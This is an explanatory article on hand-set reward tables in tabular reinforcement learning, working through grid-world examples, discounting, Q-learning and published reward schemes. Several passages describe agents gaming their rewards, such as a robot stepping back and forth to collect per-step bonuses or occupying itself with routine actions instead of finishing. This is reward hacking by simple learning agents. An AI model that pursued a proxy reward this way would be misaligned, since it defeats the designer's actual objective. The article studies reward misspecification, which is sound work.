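# Hand-set reward tables in tabular reinforcement learning: how the numbers specify an objective and steer the learned policy

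## What a reward table is and how an agent uses it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numbers called rewards. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward. Over many attempts, it moves towards behaviour that brings more total reward. In tabular reinforcement learning, the problem is small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for every action in every situation it can meet. The usual teaching example is a robot moving around a grid.

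For a grid, designers often set the rewards by hand in a reward table, a short list that gives one number to each kind of cell: a large positive number for the goal, a slightly negative one for ordinary floor, and a large negative one for a place the robot should avoid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward as "part of the model, not a fact of nature". The agent cannot tell whether the numbers were chosen well.

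### A small grid and its table

For example, a robot starts in the top-left corner of a nine-cell grid and has to reach the top-right corner. A forbidden cell lies directly between the two corners.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Start | Forbidden | Goal |
| Row 2 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Row 3 | Ordinary | Charging | Ordinary |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and the designer has written this reward table:

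| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Robot enters the goal (the run ends) | +10 |
| Robot enters an ordinary cell, or returns to the start | −0.1 |
| Robot enters the forbidden cell (the run continues) | −10 |
| Robot enters the charging cell | +0.5 |
| Robot bumps into the edge and stays where it is | −0.1 |

The grid, the moves and the table make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task that requires a series of decisions. The cells are its states and the four moves are its actions. A transition is one step from a state to the next through an action. Transitions can involve chance. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of university lecture notes, uses a grid in which the robot moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. In the nine-cell grid, every move succeeds. An episode is one run from the start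 until the robot enters a terminal cell, which here is the goal.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The state in this grid is just the robot's position. It doesn't include whether the robot is charged, so the robot receives +0.5 every time it enters the charging cell.

The quantity the agent maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards along a run with later ones scaled down:

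G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 60% as much. Gao gives two everyday reasons for discounting. People prefer the same reward sooner, and the future is uncertain, so γ = 0.9 can represent a 10% chance that the run ends at each step. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum of rewards finite even when a run never ends, which makes sums easy to compare.

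### What the numbers add up to

A designer filling in the table scores one kind of cell at a time, as even experts tend to do. The agent's return depends on whole runs. Here are three ways of reaching the goal:

| Run | Rewards in order | Return, no discounting | Return, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the forbidden cell | −10, +10 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Round by the middle row | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +10 | 9.7 | 8.29 |
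| Round, with one stop to charge | −0.1, −0.1, +0.5, −0.1, −0.1, +10 | 10.1 | 7.83 |

Without discounting, the run with a charging stop scores higher than the direct route, and repeated returns to the charger raise the score without limit. At γ = 0.95, the direct route scores higher. The stop delays the +10 by two steps, which alone reduces its discounted value by 0.84, far more than the two extra step rewards subtract. The charging bonus would have to exceed about 1.01 to make the stop worthwhile, compared with 0.1 without discounting. The discount factor therefore helps define the objective, just as the table entries do.

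Designers do not always treat the discount factor γ as part of the objective. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare journeys without discounting, which they describe as the generally accepted reading of a task with a definite end. Nearly all the papers they reviewed use discounting anyway because it helps training. A designer who sets γ to 0.95 only to help training also changes which run has the highest return.

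Every table contains exchange rates of this kind, which are easy to calculate when there is no discounting. With rewards of −0.1 for entering an ordinary cell and −10 for entering the forbidden one, entering the forbidden cell instead of an ordinary one reduces the return by 9.9, as much as 99 extra steps would. The robot therefore does better to cross the forbidden cell if the way round is more than 99 steps longer. The risk it should accept also depends on these two rewards. If a shortcut beside the forbidden cell saves two steps, it adds 0.2 to the return, while a slip into the cell reduces the return by 9.9. The shortcut therefore has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a slip is below about 2%. The designer may consider that threshold far too high, but it follows from the rewards even if nobody calculated it.

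A reward table can rank outcomes as people do and still rank gambles over those outcomes differently. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a successful drive a return of 10, a car left parked 0, and a crash −50, which is the order any sensible person would put them in. But a drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Knox marks this as a mismatch with the human ordering. With these numbers, driving has a higher expected return than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

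*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) objects to combining several aims into one number. It calls adjusting that number until the behaviour looks acceptable "a semi-blind manual process", and says this leaves engineers to make trade-offs that other people should make. It also notes that outcomes may not change in proportion to the weights. In the nine-cell grid with γ = 0.95, for example, raising the charging bonus from 0 to 1 does not change the best route from the start, but raising it from 1 to 1.02 changes the route completely.

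The size of a single entry means little by itself. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, define a human-aligned reward function as one that matches a given preference ordering over whole runs, and note that only the proportions between the weights matter for this. For example, multiplying every entry by three does not change the ranking of runs.

### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

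A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. A fixed list of moves is enough in a grid where every move succeeds, but in Gao's slippery grid, "down, down, right, right, right" can leave the robot in any of several cells, so it needs an action for whichever cell it reaches. An optimal policy has the highest expected return under the table as written.

Finding one takes two further quantities. The value function V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards. The Q-value Q(s, a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. Every policy has its own values; the ones of interest here assume the best possible behaviour after the current step. The Bellman optimality equation ties each of these Q-values to those one step later:

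Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) )

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each one. R is the entry from the reward table, and "max" selects the best action a′ available from s′. A terminal cell adds nothing beyond the reward for entering it. When every move succeeds, the sum has only one term.

For the nine-cell grid one can solve the equation by working backwards from the goal, with γ = 0.95. The cell directly below the goal has value 10, because one move up earns the +10 at once. The middle cell is one step further away, so its value is −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4. Continuing in this way fills the grid:

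| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8.29 | 10.00 | Goal |
| Row 2 | 8.83 | 9.40 | 10.00 |
| Row 3 | 8.89 | 8.83 | 9.40 |

At the start, moving down has a Q-value of 8.29 and moving right into the forbidden cell has −0.5, so the optimal policy goes round the cell. Bumping into the wall has a Q-value of 7.77, close to the best, because a wasted move only delays the robot slightly if it acts optimally afterwards. The forbidden cell itself has a value of 10 because the robot receives the −10 on entering, and only the goal lies ahead after that. The charging bonus affects the choice of route only from the bottom-left corner, where three equally short routes lead to the goal without crossing the forbidden cell. The bonus makes the robot prefer the two that pass through the charger.

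When chance affects where an action leads, the sum in the equation averages over the possible outcomes. Gao's grid has one exit worth +1, another worth −1, and −0.04 for each other cell. In the third cell of the top row, going down leads straight towards the +1 exit but past the −1 exit. Averaged over the possible slips, going down is worth 0.6323 and going left is worth 0.6511, so the robot takes the longer route to the left for a gain of less than 0.02.

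### Learning the values by trial

Solving the equation directly requires knowing the transition probabilities. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. The agent keeps its own table of Q-values, separate from the designer's reward table and usually filled with zeros at first. After every step it corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) )

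Here r is the reward just received, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that shows this formula with the actual numbers filled in at every step. The tool's defaults are α = 0.3 and γ = 0.95.

With those settings, suppose the robot has completed one episode by the middle row. Its last move, up into the goal, raised that move's Q-value from 0 to 0.3 × 10 = 3. The Q-value of the move before that, from the middle cell to the right, went from 0 to 0.3 × −0.1 = −0.03, because the best Q-value in the next cell was still 0. In the second episode the robot makes the same move from the middle cell. The reward is still −0.1, but the best Q-value in the next cell is now 3, so the evidence for the move's value is −0.1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.75. The correction is 0.3 × (2.75 + 0.03) = 0.834, and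 the new Q-value is 0.804. The correct value is 9.4. Reaching it takes many more visits, and the value of the goal spreads backwards about one cell per visit. Jueng reports that this backward spread is what most often confuses students.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest current Q-value could settle on the first action that worked. The common remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which makes the agent act at random a fixed fraction of the time. Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but real training runs stop sooner. Jueng ran Q-learning ten times for 50,000 episodes on a 5×5 grid and compared the results with an exact solution. On average, the learned action was optimal in 98.5% of states, and the errors were in cells the agent rarely visited.

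### The true objective, the optimal policy and the learned policy

The true objective is what the designer wants to achieve, measured separately from the reward table. The optimal policy under the table may not achieve this objective. The learned policy, which a particular algorithm produces through training, may also differ from the optimal policy.

Recent formal work includes these gaps in its definitions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates the designer's own reward function from the proxy that the agent optimises, because people's preferences are hard to specify exactly. *RDA* (2026) defines automated reward design as finding the reward function whose learned policy scores best on a separate measure of how well behaviour fits the designer's instruction. That definition includes the learning algorithm, so the best table for one algorithm may not be the best for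 another. *MLREF* (2026), on reward functions written with language models, uses a similar definition but also claims that the choice of reward function "entirely determines the behavior that is learned". An experiment by Jueng shows that this claim is too strong.

The 5×5 grid has a goal worth +10 and two pits that end the episode, normally worth −10 each. Jueng changed the pits to +5. By exact calculation, the best policy still goes to the goal, for a return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the nearest pit. But Q-learning ended in a pit in all ten runs, because the pit was closer and kept ending episodes before the agent could discover the goal. With the pits at +20, the agent again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this time the pit was optimal. Although the behaviour looks the same, the +5 result is a training failure that more exploration might have fixed, while the +20 result is reward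 misspecification. Training worked at +20, but the table rewarded the wrong task, so better training would only make the agent do that task more reliably.

The standard advice on filling in a reward table is to reward the result and let the agent work out how to reach it. Knox and colleagues find this advice in nearly the same words in the two standard textbooks, Russell and Norvig's on artificial intelligence and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning. They phrase it themselves as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Sutton and Barto add that a designer who knows something about good behaviour should build that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

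Knox illustrates the difference with two tables for a grid in which the robot's only aim is to reach the goal quickly. In the first, the robot receives −1 for every step until it arrives, so the return is the negative of the travel time, and maximising it means arriving as fast as possible. In the second, the robot receives +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other, so a robot that steps back and forth forever collects more reward than a robot that arrives.

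The advice is harder to apply to the charging cell in the nine-cell grid. If the designer wants the robot to arrive with a full battery, charge is part of the result and belongs in the objective. If charging only helps the robot reach the goal, the +0.5 rewards a method, and the robot can collect it without ever getting there.

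## How designers choose the numbers in practice

Published reward tables tend to look like the one for the nine-cell grid. Designers usually explain why a reward is positive or negative but seldom why they chose its size.

The table below compares eight schemes. Four come from teaching or research grids, including Jueng's 5×5 grid and a small maze in the tutorial *Reinforcement learning* (2024). *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) includes a large grid with a cliff along its bottom row. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a grid with lava and a robot whose battery drains 5% per step.

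The other four are closer to applications. *Maximizing UAV Cellular Connectivity with Reinforcement Learning for BVLoS Path Planning* (Behjati, Nordin and Abdullah, 2025) plans drone routes that stay within mobile-phone coverage. *Enhanced Q-Learning for Grid Navigation* (Tang and German, 2026) guides a robot around randomly placed obstacles. *VEGA* (2025) routes electric cars past charging stations. *Final Presentation*, slides from a student project of about 2018, plans a path through a warehouse for a robot that charges other devices.

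| Source | Goal | Ordinary cell | Wall bump | Forbidden zone or hazard | Charging | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jueng | +10, ends | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10, ends | – | 0.95 |
| *Reinforcement learning* | +100, ends | −1 | −∞ | – | – | – |
| *Stochastic Resetting* | +10, ends | 0 | 0 | −100, back to start, continues | – | – |
| *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* | +1, ends | 0 | – | −1, continues | Robot recharges by standing still; penalty below 10% charge | – |
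| Behjati and colleagues | +10 | −1, or −0.3 in coverage | – | −10 | – | – |
| Tang and German | No separate reward | −0.05, plus progress terms | −0.30, plus progress terms, continues | Same as a wall bump | – | 0.95 |
| *VEGA* | +1,000, ends | −1, plus progress bonus | – | Penalty for an empty battery, ends | Bonus for starting and completing a charge, larger when the battery is low | – |
| *Final Presentation* | 10, plus 5 per device charged | −1 | −1 | – | +10 on first entry only | – |

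"Ends" and "continues" refer to the episode. A dash means that the scheme has no such entry or that no figure accompanies the rewards.

### Conventions and the reasons behind them

Most of the goals are worth 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The example grids in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) both use +10 for the goal and −1 for everything else. Round numbers do no harm by themselves, since only the proportions between entries matter.

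The step penalty is meant to discourage long routes. *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024), which trains drones to cover an area, explains that a flat penalty per step pushes the drone to finish early. Tang and German also explain the size of their penalty. With a negligible step penalty, their robot took roundabout paths. Above 0.1, the penalty overwhelmed the signal for getting closer to the goal, and the robot became too cautious or ended episodes early. They kept the extra collision penalty at 0.25 because higher values caused "freezing", where the robot stops exploring crowded areas. These reasons concern training and don't establish how many extra steps avoiding a collision is worth to the robot's owner.

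Designers often give hazards the same number as the goal with the sign reversed, as in three of the eight schemes. They usually reason about how outcomes should rank, which doesn't determine how large the numbers should be. A hazard penalty of 20 would fit this reasoning as well as one of 200. *Accelerated Multi-objective Task Learning using Modified Q-learning Algorithm* (2024), on a robot that cleans a table, gives the largest reward for cleaning the right cell and the largest penalty for trying to clean a cell with an object on it, and uses a small penalty to keep the robot from cleaning the same cell twice. *UAV Trajectory Optimization via Improved Noisy Deep Q-Network* (2026) gives safety terms higher weights than secondary goals so that the secondary goals do not dominate learning.

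Behjati and colleagues say their rewards should encourage good signal and short routes, but give no reason for choosing −0.3 or −10. They call the balance between the two aims decisive and suggest fine-tuning it. *VEGA* reports tuning its coefficients "via iterative experimentation". Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend repeated testing, mainly to catch agents that collect reward without doing the task.

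Some papers describe reward values in words instead of giving numbers. *Optimal Design and Implementation of an Open-source Emulation Platform* (2024), which plans trips by shared e-bikes, e-cars and e-scooters, uses negative travel time as the reward and "a large negative value" for running out of energy. In *Optimizing Search and Rescue UAV Connectivity in Challenging Terrain through Multi Q-Learning* (Qazzaz, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024), the training algorithm gives the drone a "high reward" at its destination and a "high penalty" at an obstacle. The discount factor is 0.5, so delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its value to about a thousandth. Without a number for the "high reward", a reader can't tell whether the destination still matters when it is ten steps away.

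### Same signs and order, different tasks

Jueng's table and the drone table both have +10 for the goal, −10 for the hazard and a small negative number for an ordinary cell. If entering the hazard does not end the run and there is no discounting, Jueng's step reward of −0.1 makes a detour round the hazard worthwhile up to 99 extra steps, as in the nine-cell grid. With a step reward of −1, the limit is nine. A robot facing a detour of 20 extra steps would therefore take it with a step reward of −0.1 but go through the hazard with −1.

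The tutorial maze uses +100 for the goal and −1 per step. These two entries are ten times Jueng's, so in a grid with no hazards both tables rank routes to the goal identically.

Whether a cell ends the episode can matter more than its number. Behjati and colleagues measured path length and coverage separately from the reward, and their drone learned a 52-step route with 78% of its length in reliable coverage. If the −0.3 replaces the −1 in covered cells, as their stated aim requires, this route has an undiscounted return of about −13, made up of +10 for arriving and about −23 for the earlier steps. They do not say whether entering an invalid cell ends the flight. If it does, a drone that immediately flies into one scores −10, a better return than completing the route. If the flight continues, entering the cell lowers the return.

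The sizes of the rewards also determine which risks are worth taking. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns electric cars to charging stations, with a reward of +1.0 if a car starts charging, −0.1 if the station turns it away and −0.8 if the station accepts it but the service fails. Ignoring the scheme's smaller terms and its separate penalty for late arrivals, accepting a car has a higher expected reward than turning it away whenever the chance of success is above 39%. If the reward for failure were −3 instead of −0.8, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but the threshold would be about 73%.

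Putting all the quantities on a common scale does not remove this problem. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Real-Time Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2026) converts each penalty to a number between 0 and 1 before weighting it. The detour penalty reaches 1 at 10 km, and the service-time penalty reaches 1 at 900 seconds. These caps act as weights, since halving one doubles the penalty for each kilometre or second below it. A 15 km detour is also penalised no more than a 10 km one. The paper reports an index of how evenly the cars use the stations, but uses it only for evaluation, not in the reward.

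### A cleaning robot with four reward patterns

Few designers publish what happened when they tried other numbers. In *Accelerated Task Learning Using Q-learning with Reduced State Space*, Rajamohan and Jagatheesaperumal (2025) trained a simulated robot arm with four different reward tables. The arm has to clean a tabletop with an object on one half, which means cleaning the free half, moving the object there and then cleaning the other half. The task has 18 states and takes at least eight actions from a typical start.

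All four patterns give 1 for finishing, −1 for improper actions such as cleaning while holding the object, and −0.01 for cleaning a half that is already clean. They differ in the entries below. The last two columns show the highest success rate and how many training actions the robot needed to reach it.

| Pattern | Cleaning a dirty half | Pick, place or move | Going back and forth | Training actions | Success rate |
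|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | – | 630 | 83.9% |
| r2 | 1 | −0.01 | – | 240 | 84.7% |
| r3 | 1 | +0.01 | – | 2,350 | 81.1% |
| r4 | 1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 140 | 84.8% |

Success rate can be used to compare r1 and r2 because it is separate from the reward. Average reward levelled off at 0.3 under r2 and 0.17 under r1, but that would not be enough for a comparison, because r2 also rewards the first clean half and so scores the same behaviour higher.

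The four tables mainly changed how fast the robot learned. Changing the reward for routine actions from −0.01 in r2 to +0.01 in r3 made training almost ten times as long. Rajamohan and Jagatheesaperumal say that the robot became occupied with routine actions. The starting values probably contributed, because all Q-values begin at zero. A routine action that earns +0.01 therefore immediately looks better to the robot than any action it has not tried, while one that earns −0.01 looks worse.

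Under r3, finishing is still the robot's best option, but only by a small margin. At γ = 0.3, one of the fastest settings tested, a robot that has cleaned the first half needs five routine actions and a final clean to finish. That sequence is worth about 0.0167 in total, compared with about 0.0143 for moving back and forth forever.

Pattern r4 fixes this with a penalty for switching between the same two states, and it gave the fastest training. But the penalty depends on where the robot was one step earlier, which the 18 states do not record, so the robot can receive different rewards for the same action in the same state. This breaks the Markov assumption.

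Pattern r1 came from Cruz and colleagues' earlier study of a similar task with 45 states. In that study, ordinary reinforcement learning with r1 reached a 35% success rate after a thousand episodes, compared with about 84% here after 25. The simpler task description seems to have affected the final success rate more than any of the four reward patterns did.

### Choosing reward weights by factorial design

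In *Determination of Reinforcement Learning Reward Parameters to Solve Path Planning*, Alfares and Khoogar (2024) describe the usual method as trying random values "until we accidentally reach acceptable results". They instead used a factorial design, which tests every combination of a few chosen values. Their robot moves among fixed and moving obstacles and learns with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network.

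The reward is a weighted sum of five parts: closeness to the goal (weight a1), progress towards it, with +100 on arrival (a2), closeness to obstacles (a3), change in distance from obstacles (a4) and a penalty per step (a5). After rough trials to find workable ranges, the designers tested a low and a high value of each weight, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Each training run took 12 to 30 hours. Every trained robot made three sets of 1,000 attempts in an environment with a different layout of obstacles, and its success rate was the share of attempts that reached the goal. This measure does not depend on the weights, so it allows a fair comparison.

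The weights a1 and a2 made almost no difference. Averaging over them gives these success rates:

| Step penalty (a5) | Change in distance from obstacles (a4) | a3 = 0.01 | a3 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 45% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 29% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 2 | 66% | 78% |

Raising the step penalty added about 38 percentage points on average, far more than any other change, but Alfares and Khoogar call its effect negligible. They name a4, a3 and a1 as the weights that matter and recommend a high a4 with a low a3, which is the worst pairing in their results. They then report 98.2% success with the recommended values. Mixed-up labels could explain these discrepancies, because the effects they describe for a4, a3 and a1 match the recorded effects of a5, a4 and a3 in direction and rank.

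The experiment therefore shows that changing only the weights can raise one algorithm's success rate from under 30% to about 95%, but it does not reliably show which weight to change. It also appears to use only one training run per combination, so the three sets of attempts measure how much results vary for a robot that has already been trained, not how much they vary between training runs.

### Rewards that change during training

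Some designers change the numbers during training. *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* keeps the rewards fixed but gradually raises the discount factor γ. The drone first learns to cover the area with a lower γ, then learns to shorten its path as γ approaches 1. An endless penalty of 1 per step has a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the same penalty reduces the return much more late in training. The earlier values of γ only help the drone learn, while the final value sets the objective.

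The objective is harder to identify when the reward weights keep changing. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Path Planning for Optimal Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, Yadav, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use three weights to combine rewards for distance, obstacles and direction. They describe the weights as "adaptively tuned" but introduce them without values or an update rule. If such weights never stop changing, the Q-values have no fixed target, and the entries for rarely visited cells reflect old weights. Yadav and colleagues also scale rewards by γ raised to the number of steps remaining, so rewards near the end of a route count for more. Their parameter lists give γ = 0.99, but the values in their 4×4 example (1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on) fit γ = 0.75.

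Gharbi (2024), in *A dynamic reward-enhanced Q-learning approach for efficient path planning and obstacle avoidance*, uses "dynamic" to mean that the reward varies with the robot's distance from the goal and from the nearest obstacle. The formula stays the same throughout training. Gharbi compared this reward with a simpler scheme that has one fixed amount for arriving or colliding and a smaller one for moving closer or further away. Over 20 repetitions in each of three layouts, the robot with the dynamic reward needed fewer steps to reach the goal. It also received a lower average reward, 2.9 against 3.5 in the first layout, although the abstract reports higher average rewards. Because the two schemes give different rewards for the same move, only the step counts can be used to compare the routes.

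## Ordinary cells and goals: how the step reward sets the route

The step reward is usually the smallest reward in the table in magnitude, but the robot receives it far more often than any other. Its total grows with the length of the run, so a small change to it can reverse the robot's choice between ending the run quickly with a bad outcome and taking longer to reach a good one.

### A corridor with two exits

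A robot stands in a corridor with an exit at each end. The exit worth −1 is one move away, and the exit worth +1 is n moves away. Every move succeeds, the robot receives a reward of −c for each ordinary cell it enters, and there is no discounting.

The near exit gives a return of −1. On the way to the far exit the robot enters n − 1 ordinary cells, so the return is 1 − (n − 1)c. The bad exit is therefore the better choice when

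(n − 1)c > 2

For n = 5, the threshold is c = 0.5. At a penalty of 0.4 per cell, walking to the good exit gives a return of −0.6, which beats the −1 from the bad exit. At 0.6 the return falls to −1.4, so the robot does better to leave by the bad exit, even though every ordinary cell still has a higher reward than that exit.

The 2 in the formula is the difference between the two exit rewards. If the designer raises the good exit's reward to +10, the difference becomes 11 and the threshold for n = 5 rises to 2.75. A longer corridor lowers the threshold. With exit rewards of +1 and −1 and n = 21, a penalty of just over 0.1 per cell is enough to make the robot leave by the wrong exit.

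### Russell and Norvig's grid

Choosing a route is harder when moves have random outcomes, because a short route can risk ending at the wrong exit. The standard example is a grid of four columns and three rows in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* of Russell and Norvig's textbook (third edition). Gao's slippery grid is the same grid upside down. The letters below mark cells where the best move depends on the step reward.

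| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary | +1 exit |
| Row 2 | Ordinary | Wall | D | −1 exit |
| Row 3 | Start | A | B | C |

As in Gao's version, a move slips to each side 10% of the time. A robot that hits a wall or the edge stays where it is and still receives the step reward.

The third edition gives the robot the reward of every cell it occupies, including the start. A run that reaches the +1 exit after ten moves therefore scores 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6. The fourth edition attaches rewards to transitions. According to the caption that Hahsler quotes in *MDP*, a set of worked programs for the textbook, entering an exit brings +1 or −1 and every other move brings −0.04. The same run then scores 0.64, because only nine of its ten moves bring −0.04. Every run that ends at an exit scores 0.04 more under the fourth edition's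 convention, so both conventions rank routes identically. Hahsler's value for the start is 0.745, compared with 0.705 in the third edition.

In *gridworld.py*, part of the Berkeley teaching code, DeNero and Klein apply the step reward when the robot leaves an ordinary cell. This convention doesn't change the best route either.

Solving the Bellman equation without discounting for every possible step reward divides the rewards into ten ranges, each with its own optimal policy. Russell and Norvig show the policies for four ranges and mention six others, which agrees with this count. Their main example uses a step reward of −0.04.

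| Step reward | Start | A | B | C | D | Value or range in the third edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6497 | Right | Right | Right | Up | Right | Below −1.6284 |
| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | Right | Right | Right | Up | Up | – |
| −1.5643 to −0.7311 | Right | Right | Up | Up | Up | – |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | Up | Right | Up | Up | Up | – |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | Up | Right | Up | Left | Up | −0.4278 to −0.0850 |
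| −0.0850 to −0.0448 | Up | Left | Up | Left | Up | – |
| −0.0448 to −0.0274 | Up | Left | Left | Left | Up | −0.04 |
| −0.0274 to −0.0221 | Up | Left | Left | Left | Left | – |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Up | Left | Left | Down | Left | −0.0221 to 0 |
| Above 0 | Any | Any | Any | Down | Left | Above 0 |

For every negative step reward, the best move in the top row is right, and the best move in the cell above the start is up. Two of the third edition's boundaries, −1.6284 and −0.4278, differ slightly from the exact solution. The change of convention can't explain the differences, because it doesn't change any of the thresholds.

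### Why each route changes

When the step reward is **below −1.6284**, Russell and Norvig describe life as "so painful" that the robot heads for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1. The corridor formula explains most of this. Cell D is one move from the −1 exit and two from the +1 exit, so if every move succeeded, the robot would take the −1 exit once the step reward fell below −2. Slips raise this threshold to about −1.65, because the route to the +1 exit takes longer on average and may end at the −1 exit anyway. For this range, Gao still has the robot in D turn towards the +1 exit, which is best only for step rewards down to −1.6497. The start is four moves from the −1 exit and five from the +1 exit, and from there the robot heads for the −1 exit.

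**When the step reward is between −0.4278 and −0.0850**, the robot always heads for the +1 exit by the shortest route. Cell C is the last to switch to this exit because it is one move from the −1 exit and four from the +1 exit. It switches when the step penalty falls below two-thirds if moves are reliable, or below 0.4526 if the robot can slip. Two five-move routes lead from the start to the +1 exit, one over the top and one along the bottom and up through D. The robot takes the top route because it has less chance of slipping into the −1 exit. At step penalties above 0.7311, the bottom route is better because accidentally ending early then avoids more in step penalties than it loses in exit reward.

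If a slip does take the robot to B, it goes up through D, right beside the −1 exit.

**At −0.04.** The robot in B now takes the long way round to the left, as in Gao's calculation. The table below breaks that choice down into time and risk, with the robot following the −0.04 policy everywhere else:

| From cell B | Average number of moves | Chance of ending at the −1 exit |
|---|---|---|
| Up through D | 4.1 | 12.2% |
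| Left, the long way round | 8.4 | 2.6% |

The long way lowers the chance of the bad exit by 9.6 percentage points. Each point is worth 0.02, because the robot gets +1 instead of −1, so the extra safety is worth about 0.192. The long way also takes about 4.29 extra moves, and 0.192 / 4.29 gives the threshold of 0.0448 per move. The textbook's step reward of −0.04 is just below this threshold in size, and with −0.045 the robot would take the shortcut.

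When the step reward is **between −0.0221 and 0**, each move loses so little reward that the robot takes no risk of entering the −1 exit. In D it pushes left against the wall until a slip carries it up or down, which takes five moves on average. In C it pushes down against the edge and waits for a slip to the left, which takes ten. Choosing left in C would take only 1.1 moves on average, but the robot would end up in the −1 exit one time in nine. From B, the trip to the +1 exit now averages 10.3 moves and never ends in the −1 exit.

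**When the step reward is above 0**, every extra step adds to the return, so the robot avoids both exits forever. In C and D it uses the same wall-pushing moves as before, and in the cell beside the +1 exit it moves left, away from the goal. Everywhere else any move will do. Without discounting, any positive step reward has this effect, because the total can grow without limit. A designer can make the step reward positive by accident, for example by adding the same constant to every entry.

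The ranges of step reward that produce the same policy vary widely in width. In *CS 486/686 Assignment 4*, Gao (2019) asks students to try step rewards from −1.6 to −0.5 in steps of 0.1. In the exact solution, the policy changes only twice, between −1.6 and −1.5 and between −0.8 and −0.7. Nearly halving the penalty from −1.5 to −0.8 leaves the policy unchanged, while moving from −0.05 to −0.04 sends the robot in B the other way.

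Most of these changes also affect cells that a robot seldom visits when it begins at the start. For any step reward between −0.7311 and 0, its intended route is up the left side and along the top. Hahsler tested a hand-written policy that goes up wherever it can and then right along the top. This policy sends a robot in C into the −1 exit, which is a terrible move when the step reward is −0.04. Yet over 1,000 simulated runs from the start, it averaged 0.699, against 0.737 for the optimal policy, so a test that always begins there could easily miss the mistake.

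### When the size of the goal reward matters

If the goal is the only way to end the run and every step has a negative reward, the size of the goal reward doesn't affect the route. *CS 4804 Homework 8 Solution Sketches*, from a university course, compares two tables that both give −1 per move, one of which adds 10 for reaching the goal. Both lead to the quickest route, because the extra 10 raises the return of every route equally.

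The size of the step reward matters once there is something to trade off against reaching the goal, such as another exit. In the 4×3 grid, multiplying both exit rewards by ten also multiplies every step-reward threshold by ten. With exits of +10 and −10, the step reward of −0.1 from Jueng's table corresponds to −0.01 in the original grid, where the robot takes no risks. A step reward of −1, as in the drone table of Behjati and colleagues, corresponds to −0.1, where the robot in B takes the shortcut past the bad exit. This comparison leaves out discounting, which Jueng uses.

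### Zero step reward and the discount factor

With a zero step reward and no discounting, the robot earns the same return however long it takes to reach the goal. In the same homework, a knight on a chessboard has to reach the top-right corner, with a reward for arriving and zero for every other move. All squares have the same value, so any legal move is as good as any other. The solution suggests either giving each move a negative reward or adding a discount factor. Either change makes the knight take the fastest route, which never needs more than six moves.

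When delay doesn't reduce the return, the robot may also never reach the goal. If every route to the goal is worth +10, a step away from the goal has the same Q-value as a step towards it, because the robot can still turn round later. The robot can therefore step back and forth forever, choosing only moves that are tied for best, and collect nothing. If it chooses at random among tied moves, it will eventually reach the goal.

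Discounting removes the tie between shorter and longer routes to the goal. With a zero step reward, reaching a goal worth G in n moves gives a return of γⁿ⁻¹G, which shrinks with every extra move. If moves always succeed and the goal is the only reward, the shortest route is best for any positive G and any γ between 0 and 1.

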